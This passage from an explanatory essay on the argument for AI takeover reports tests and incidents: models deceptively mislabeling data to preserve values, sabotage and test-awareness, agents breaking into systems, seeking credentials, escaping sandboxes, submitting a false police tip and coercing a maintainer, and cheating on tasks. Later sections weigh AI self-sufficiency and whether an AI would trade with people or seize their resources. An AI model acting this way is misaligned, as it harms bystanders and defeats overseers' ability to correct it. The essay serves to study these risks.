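Vague instructions made it easier for models to give wrong labels. When the researchers defined compliance more strictly, Mythos Preview's error rate under the first warning dropped to 6.7%, mostly because it stopped giving either label. But some models still gave wrong labels when explicitly allowed to decline, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 26.7% of the time. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the original test, with rates between 1.1% and 14.4% for the four the researchers single out. However, the transcripts concerned values that Claude models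 in particular tend to defend.

This test fits Bostrom's prediction about unchanged goals better than any of the other staged tests. The models acted dishonestly so that future models would keep refusing to help with surveillance. Many people share that value, and nothing in the experiment suggests a wish for power. The danger is that an AI with worse values could protect them in the same way, making it harder for people to correct.

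The labelling prompts mentioned training, but GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, has raised the subject by itself. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research described what they noticed while reading transcripts from standard tests of the model. It occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models, even in settings that mentioned neither training nor future models. For example, it reasoned that a misaligned action might make similar actions more likely later, and took that into account when deciding what to do.

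GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning developed from the model's efforts to work out what training would reward. That would make it a by-product of seeking high scores rather than a sign of an independent long-term goal. But a misaligned AI would need the same kind of reasoning to behave well in training and keep its own goals for later, as in the treacherous turn. OpenAI has also found it in an internal model. In some cases that model asked for its outputs to be left out of training, or for a run to receive a negative reward, which a model that cared only about its score would be unlikely to do.

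A weakness of all these staged tests is that the model may notice the staging. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the suspicion made little visible difference. But OpenAI says that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, and Apollo Research gave it as a reason for being unable to assess Claude Opus 4.6 properly, as Ivanov noted. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

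### Incidents on real systems

Models have also affected real people and companies, though usually during tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

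In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. During the task, it also tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It was seeking resources on a small scale, but as a means to complete a task that people had assigned.

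Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called its behaviour reckless. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. In a later simulation built to resemble the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

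Other incidents fit the same pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had used an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, and that the model exceeded its limits in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. These cases are better evidence about step 3 than about whether models seek power. People were slow to notice some of the intrusions, but they could still investigate the models, retrain them and cut off their access.

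The actions described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on their own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

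The false tip in that headline is a different kind of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned several kinds of action but "did not rule out form submissions". That explains why the model submitted the form better than it explains why the model made up a sighting. The model had nothing resembling power to gain from the tip. Police records show that the tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

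Evidence from ordinary use is thinner. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs and found no long-term strategic deception. Such figures include only what a monitor catches. When Anthropic tested one newer type of monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's written insistence that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor too.

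At least one agent has tried to coerce someone outside a test. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected the agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to make them reconsider. Lynch and colleagues cite this as a real-world warning sign, though the agent used coercion for a small goal, getting some code accepted.

### Does cheating stop when the instructions are clear?

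If models break rules mainly because they misunderstand them, stating the rules plainly should help. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Even then, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more after a warning.

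The rate also varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. Some of the most capable models are among those that cheat least, so cheating does not simply increase with ability. Developers seem to have considerable influence over it.

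In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The indifferent agent that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe would do the same, but so would a careless agent that never checked who owned the file.

Cheating could still lead to something worse. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment on a model trained in real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The model was experimental, but the result suggests one way that training on narrow tasks might produce the broader misalignment that step 1 needs.

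### How models choose between cooperation and conflict

Steps 4 and 5 concern what an AI would do when it and another party could each hurt the other. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios, on subjects such as military escalation and election manipulation. In each, two sides choose at the same time. Most of the scenarios have the structure of one of three well-known games:

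- Prisoner's Dilemma: each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.
- Chicken: each side would like the other to back down, and the worst result for both is that neither does.
- Stag Hunt: both sides do best if both cooperate, but a side that expects the other to defect should defect too.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the model plays a defence minister who must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival country makes the same decision. Across all the scenarios, 61% of the models' choices were the best ones for the two sides combined. The table shows this percentage for some of the models.

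| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the better choice for a player who cares only about its own side, so a low score there is not a mistake. It also doesn't show that the model is self-interested, because the model is acting for the minister. The Stag Hunt results are more worrying for the prospects of peace. In that game, neither side gains by defecting against a partner that cooperates, so distrust is the obstacle to cooperation, and GPT-5.2 still cooperated only 31% of the time. Changing the games improved the outcomes by up to 31%, and adding a mediator worked best.

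Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of test-awareness in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in only 0.34% of samples on average. That may be an undercount, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Claude Opus 4.5, the most cooperative model in the table, scored nearly 80% on a different measure of test-awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

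Both sides in the games also have the same kinds of choices and payoffs. A model that cooperates with an equal might treat a weaker party differently, especially one whose work it no longer needs.

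## How much does AI depend on people today, and when could that end?

Step 2 of the argument requires an AI that can do without people. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, tests for this by asking whether the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems that would pass this test, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots it would need to pass.

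The test depends on what exists in the world as well as on how capable the AI is. Cotra wouldn't count an AI as self-sufficient if it could run a power station through robots but the power company still employed people and owned no robots. If everyone died, the AI would have to build and deploy the robots before the grid failed, though she allows that it might find a creative solution.

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would therefore destroy itself too, but more slowly. Power stations would run out of fuel or shut down after a fault, and nobody would restart them. Copies running on solar panels might last longer, but their chips and cables would eventually wear out with nothing to replace them. This dependence gives an AI that cares about the future a strong reason to wait. It protects people less from an AI that misjudges how much it needs them, or one that could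 achieve what it wants in a few days.

Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes for the technology publication Understanding AI, puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is about physical work.

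### What people still do

Electricity is AI's most urgent need, and people build and maintain the power stations and repair the lines. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so data centres also need working pumps and fans, and people to repair them. People keep the network running too. Lee mentions workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them.

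Machines are already good at finding some faults. At a GlobalFoundries chip plant in Singapore, two four-legged Spot robots have completed more than 90,000 inspections since April, with a 99% success rate, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). But inspections only locate faults, and a person or another machine still has to fix them. In early 2027, GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, to see which jobs it could do. The two companies call this the first programme of its kind in chip manufacturing.

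Chip plants already automate much of their routine work, but servicing the machines is harder to automate. Samsung has formed a team to put robots in its plants, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects it to start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for unmanned*, reports that the three companies are working together on charging standards for the mobile robots in their plants. The eventual aim is a plant with no workers, but the companies still have a long way to go, as they are still agreeing on how to charge the robots.

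Samsung aims to have unmanned chip plants by 2030. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) links the plan to a costly dispute over bonuses. Here, as with AI, leverage is whatever makes the other side worse off if you refuse to cooperate. Samsung's workers have leverage because Samsung still needs them to run its plants.

A chip plant also relies on a long chain of suppliers. The work Cotra says AIs would have to do for themselves includes mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and constructing buildings and power sources for the chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that thousands of other components go into this process, and that companies may have less incentive to automate production of the obscure ones. Lee adds that if a material comes from a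 mine in Chile, and a robot there can do only 99% of the work, somebody has to be at the mine to do the rest.

Transport is further along. Waymo already has working driverless cars, but Lee expects it to need years to expand to most taxis. Regulators can also slow that expansion. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a report that California had banned Waymo's cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. In warehouses, the logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

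The last input is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know unwritten details, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

### How many robots are there?

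Humanoid robots could, in principle, take over jobs in places built for human bodies, and their numbers are growing very quickly. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies produced roughly 16,000 in 2025. Companies shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, bringing that year's total to over 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

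These counts are uncertain. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts global shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100 robots, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts them at more than 22,000.

Most of these robots do little of the work that keeps AI running. By Counterpoint's count, over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, performances, research and data production. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, about 4,000 robots combined. Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places.

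If humanoid robots became useful and demand for them surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million is plausible. The tightest constraint is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer production could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went to them.

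Robot factories would also need people at first. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000–120,000. Denain and Rivière don't account for robots building other robots or superintelligent AI directing the expansion, either of which could speed it up considerably.

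A simple calculation helps locate the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. Counterpoint expects shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. If they start at 50,000 and double every year, the cumulative total would pass 100 million in 2036. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments by 2030, which implies growth of about 80% a year from the same starting point. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million in 2038.

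Lee suggests that replacing human workers would take 100 million to a billion robots. So the choice between these two growth rates explains very little of the gap between a ten-year forecast and a fifty-year one. The gap depends more on whether today's machines are early versions of a robot that could replace a worker, and whether growth this fast could last.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra suspects that humanoids are not very useful yet mainly because they have bad "brains". If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies fall well short too, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip something firmly enough to lift it without crushing it. Collier brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may not have the sensors to record what a hand feels, and so may be unable to collect the data to train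 a robot on it. The usual reply is that robots can use other senses, as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of their cameras.

Some recent evidence favours Cotra. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robotics company Figure tested its humanoids on tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. Training on the company's data on human behaviour raised the share of trials completed from 9% to 56%. But the robots still failed 44% of the time, and failures would matter more in work such as repairing a power station.

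Lee's stronger argument is about durability. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a million robots each needed one repair a week, people or machines would have to make about 143,000 repairs a day, and any robots doing the repairs would break down too. The shipment figures don't show how long a robot lasts.

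Six years before the debate, he watched a small wheeled robot made by Starship deliver lunches at a university and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thinks they needed no major breakthrough, and suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins held them back.

Cotra expects AI companies to move faster than that. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will probably delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI systems have the necessary abilities. A chip plant doesn't share a public road with other drivers, and demand for AI chips gives its owner a strong reason to expand. Lee agrees that building more plants would be profitable, but doubts that replacing their workers would bring large gains, because the routine jobs are probably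 automated already.

Lee and Cotra therefore disagree about what progress would look like. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of a job and a person to do the rest, for instance by carrying parts to a robot arm or repairing it. Output could then grow enormously while AI still depended on people. So he would watch humanoids in particular, including their cost and ease of repair. He concedes that large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids would prove him wrong even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs that they could handle. Cotra would count any automation that kept taking over more of the work AI depends on.

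She has two answers to Lee's thought experiment about the vanished chip workers. Companies could train AI on the workers' skills before anyone disappeared, because automating those jobs is profitable. Or AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second answer is more important because it would also cover the obscure suppliers that nobody had bothered to automate. But it assumes that the AI would have enough time to learn this way and could cope with the loss of the machines it broke.

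Cotra's forecast also allows for a route that doesn't depend on mass-producing robots. A superintelligence in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably work something out eventually, but that a new technology of this kind might take decades. He compares it to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways but nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Robot counts are almost useless for judging this route, and Cotra says it is hard to set a low upper limit on its probability.

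### Tens of millions, thousands or a few

AI would need fewer and fewer people before it needed none. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

She imagines a stage at which millions of robots do most of the physical work and only thousands of people fill the gaps. These people wouldn't need to be experts, because the AI could watch through head-mounted cameras and instruct them through earpieces. Lee thinks something like this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would take tens of millions of people, since the gaps are scattered over mines, forests and cable routes worldwide.

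The number of people an AI needs matters because it could depend on some people's labour without needing humanity's consent. A technician who replaces a failed part in a data centre is following a work order, and may not know what the computers are doing or who sent the order. An AI could pay such workers, threaten them, or lie to them about whom they work for, and the rest of humanity would have no say.

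Tens of millions of workers in many countries and trades could still cause an AI serious trouble. It would struggle to deceive or threaten all of them for long, and a strike at a few crucial plants could interrupt its supply of chips. A few thousand workers would be far easier to control. Cotra worries most about the point when an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough to support a takeover.

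She also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She mentions the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a misaligned AI becomes self-sufficient partly by manipulating people into building what it needs. Human extinction is a bad plan for an AI that depends on human labour, but people could still lose control, or be disarmed, while some of them kept the electricity supply running.

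AI's dependence on human workers may not prevent mass death either. Forty million workers would be only about one person in 200. The true number would be higher, because those workers would need farmers, doctors and many others to support them. Killing billions would also severely disrupt the remaining supply chains. Still, needing some people would not require an AI to keep everyone alive.

There will probably also be a period when nobody knows whether AI is self-sufficient. Cotra expects robots to do most of the work by then, with people doing odd jobs and nobody sure how replaceable those people are. The AI might not know either. It could test a single factory by sending the workers home for a month, but it couldn't easily test the whole world economy that way, and wrongly concluding that it could do without people could be fatal to it.

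### When people add nothing

In a later post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones, adequacy, parity and supremacy, which go from AI barely managing without people to AI doing better without them. She defines each by what would happen to an industry's output if people or AI disappeared from it.

An industry reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing all the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Farming today has not reached adequacy, because although tractors and harvesters do a huge amount of the work, output would fall to zero without people.

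The following numbers are invented to illustrate the definitions. In each case, the industry makes 100 units with people and AI working together.

| Milestone | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 40 | 39 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

Computer chess has already reached supremacy. A person paired with a chess program can avoid making its play worse by deferring to it on every move, but then contributes nothing. In an industry at that stage, people would add less value than it costs to feed them and manage their work.

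Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip plants to power stations. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and make chips. After that, she thinks automating production would mainly require deploying the AI widely and building enough machines for it to control. Lee thinks building and maintaining those machines is the slow part.

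Once AI production reaches supremacy, people would be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable result, such as mining ore or blowing something up. Every country would rely entirely on automated armed forces, and Cotra thinks AI systems could then easily take over the world if they wanted to. This stage comes well after AI first becomes self-sufficient.

Step 2 could therefore be true in a weak sense long before it is true in a strong one. In the table, an AI that removed people at adequacy would survive but lose 95% of its output, a large loss to weigh against whatever it gained by removing them. A patient AI might accept that loss if it could rebuild. Starting from 5 units and doubling its output every year, it would pass 100 again in less than five years. If each doubling took ten years, recovery would take more than four decades, and the AI would have a much stronger reason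 to keep people working.

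## Once machines could do all the work, would people still be worth trading with?

An AI that could survive without people might still profit from employing them. Economists have long argued that one party can gain from trading with another that is worse at everything, and several writers have applied this argument to AI. The argument is sound if both sides keep what they own, but an AI able to take people's land and electricity might gain more by taking them than by trading.

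### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

Suppose an AI has 100 hours of machine time and a town has 100 hours of human labour. Both can make parts and do repairs, at these rates:

| | Parts per hour | Repairs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 5 |
| People | 1 | 1 |

The AI is twenty times as fast as people at making parts and five times as fast at repairs. But for each repair, the AI gives up four parts it could have made in that time, while people give up only one. Economists say people have a comparative advantage in repairs, because they give up fewer parts to do each one.

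The AI needs 100 repairs. If it does them itself, it spends 20 hours on them and makes 1,600 parts in the other 80. The people, working alone, make 100 parts. If the people do the repairs instead, in exchange for two parts each, the AI can spend all 100 hours making parts. It makes 2,000 and hands over 200, so it keeps 200 more than before. The people get 200 parts instead of 100. Any rate between one and four parts per repair leaves both sides better off.

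The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) used this principle to argue, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI outdid them at every task. In his example, some amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer in the same time, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human should see the patient.

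Technologists often reply that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society will also find more valuable uses for it. As long as computing power is limited, somebody has to choose where to use it, and the least valuable jobs go to people.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people could gain from trade and still not earn enough to live on. In the town, nobody will pay more than four parts for a repair, because the AI can do one for that. If a person needed five parts for every hour worked to stay alive, they would starve, even though trading would still get them more than working alone.

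### When the land is worth more than the labour

The town also takes up land, and its people use food and electricity. Suppose the AI could use these resources to run machines for another 30 hours. It would make 600 more parts, compared with the 200 it gained from trade. The AI would do better to take the resources unless the fight reduced its output by 400 parts or more. If the same resources could run machines for only five hours, taking them would yield 100 parts, and the AI would do better to trade.

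Accepting a lower price won't always save the people. Their 100 repairs spare the AI 20 hours of machine time. If their land and electricity could run machines for more than 20 hours, the AI would lose by keeping them even if they worked for nothing. If the land and electricity could run machines for between 10 and 20 hours, taking the resources would be better for the AI than trading at two parts per repair. But the AI would do better still by keeping the people at work for fewer parts, and it could threaten to take their land to make them accept.

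Smith recognised this problem. His argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit because human brains don't run on chips, but AI and people both need energy. If more energy were enough to produce more computing power, Smith wrote, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people could no longer afford fuel or food. He gave two partial precedents: farm businesses that use most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes run short, and cash crops that are thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

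He doubted it would come to this. The cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that energy is not the main obstacle to making more computing power. He also expected governments to step in before people starved. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain, and asked for laws to stop data centres from using up the land and energy that people need.

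Both reassurances are weaker in the situation the six steps describe. While chips are scarce, an AI that seized a town's electricity might have no spare chips to run on it, so Smith's argument is strongest early on, when the AI probably depends on people anyway. Once machines can build chip plants, the main limits become energy and land. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and one of the worries he lists is an AI that demands to own its means of production. After a takeover, people would have neither the profits nor a government able to ration electricity.

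Yudkowsky made the argument about land in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024). He works through his own example of comparative advantage, in which two countries trade hot dogs for buns and each saves some hours of labour. He says the sums come out right because they assume that everyone's labour continues to exist. When Europeans reached the Americas, comparative advantage did not guarantee that they would gain more by trading with the inhabitants than by taking their land.

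A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In practice, feeding people takes much more sunlight than that, because crops store only a little of the light that falls on them. However small the total, an AI that pursues only its own goal would compare it with what people produce, and it could probably do more with that sunlight than they could.

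In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing people would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Even slight concern for people could outweigh a gain that small. An AI with no such concern would gain from keeping people alive only if their labour were worth more to it than the resources they use.

### Horses, cows and ants

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it didn't save them when engines arrived. Smith argues that this was because horses competed with other uses of scarce resources. Their food was getting cheaper, but stables took up land in cities and horses took up people's time, and both were worth more elsewhere.

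The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok took up the comparison with horses in *What About The Horses?* (2025), after many readers raised it against his earlier post. The discussion of that post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, includes three reasons to think people would fare better. Engines could replace horses almost perfectly, while AI may not replace people as fully. People, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital to become more productive. People also own the AIs, so they can spend the proceeds on things that other people make. The second reason seems the strongest, because the first is an assumption about how far automation will go and the third fails if an AI takes control of what people own.

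Soares also compares people to cows. He argues that farmers keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn the same matter into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse too. By the same reasoning, an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner", or into a machine it didn't have to pay. That would take far more advanced technology than the horse comparison requires, because an AI that only built robots from the metal in people's cars would already have an alternative to hiring people.

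In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* with a firm no. Besides chess, they point to doctors who work with a diagnostic AI and often do worse than the AI alone. If an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differed more from one another than people do and used less energy.

These examples don't refute Smith, who already grants that AI is better at everything. Even a superb typist may hire a secretary to free time for other work. The stronger objection is that an AI might get the same work more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagines trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault might value it at more than $77, but he won't pay that if a shop sells the same biscuit for less. Human labour would face the same competition from any machine that the AI could build and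 run for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks the comparison between humans and ants suggests that an AI would trade with us, although people often say it wouldn't because we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as clearing out pipes or cleaning the outsides of tall buildings. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams of flesh from a carcass in a day, and a small cafeteria drops perhaps 50 grams of crumbs, so the colony could probably keep the floor clean. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so a colony might accept $5 worth of sugar, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

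Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want, but an AI could talk to us. Even a simple deal, in which the weaker side moves out of the way and the stronger side doesn't kill it, can save both sides trouble. Grace also points out that we can't get most of what ants could offer by force, since all we can do is kill them and take their dirt.

But communication doesn't always lead to trade. People communicate well enough with dogs and horses to use their labour, but they train and breed them instead of bargaining. Grace also concedes that ants can do many things people can't, while people may eventually have nothing to offer that an AI lacks. People could still offer to move out of the way, but that would be worth only the effort and losses the AI would avoid by not having to remove them by force.

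### Why wages would fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh model what people would earn as machines took over more of their work. They divide all human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines become able to do harder tasks. At first this raises wages, because the economy becomes more productive and only people can do the remaining tasks. As those tasks run low, workers crowd into them and are no longer scarce.

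Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling. One of their calculations assumes ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise until machines can do roughly 83% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, wages have dropped by about 85%, even though only people can do the rest.

In the long run, wages depend on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, pay falls to what a machine earns for the same work, however much people save and invest. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that a society chooses to keep for people. Enough of these could keep wages growing. But they depend on people having the money or the votes to insist on a human judge, and an AI pursuing its own goal would have no use for one.

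Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which machines can do any job given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Wages there settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. The town has a similar limit. A repair can't sell for more than four parts because the machine time the AI would need to do it is worth four parts. If the AI learned to do 20 repairs an hour, the most a person could charge would fall to one part.

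In such an economy, people and AI can't simply specialise in different jobs. Suppose people kept one essential job, such as running power stations, while AI did everything else. AI's output would keep growing and the people's wouldn't, so a shortage of electricity would eventually limit the whole economy's growth. The economy would therefore use AI to generate electricity too, and human work would add only a little to what the machines produced. People might keep non-essential jobs in hospitality or the arts, but the cost of computing would limit their pay there as well.

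Restrepo expects labour's share of income to approach zero. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁸ operations a second at most, so eight billion of them perform fewer than 10²⁸. Computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴, by one estimate. If income were divided in proportion to computation, people would earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of it.

Workers could still earn more than before. Restrepo argues that a group of them could always wall themselves off and produce things the old way, so workers in an efficient market must earn at least as much in total as they did before AI. He concedes that the argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the group would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Smith makes the same exception. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add scarce materials such as rare earths to these limits and are much less sure that workers would gain.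 They also doubt that computing could replace athletes, since spectators want to watch human effort.

Machines may replace people slowly. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of work that computer vision can already do. It found that employing people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions so that physical work takes far more computing power than mental work. People can then keep essential physical jobs for a long time, or forever if computing power stops growing. That would fit Lee's forecast that robots will never fully replace human workers.

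All these models assume working markets, in which employers pay people for their labour and nobody takes it by force, so we can't use them to predict whether an AI would respect those markets. Restrepo says that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AI economy "we would not be missed". A strike there would therefore achieve nothing, even if wages were high.

### How much leverage would people need?

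People's leverage over an AI could come from its need for them or from the harm they can do to it. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) raises a similar concern about workers and the owners of machines. When machines give workers new abilities, employers still need the workers, who can demand a share of the profits and a say in politics. Workers lose that power as machines copy what they already do. Wealth could still be shared widely in a fully automated economy, but the people receiving it could do little to stop someone from cutting them off. This is partly because a company can own knowledge once it is in a machine, whereas useful knowledge has so far been scattered across many human brains, where nobody else can own it.

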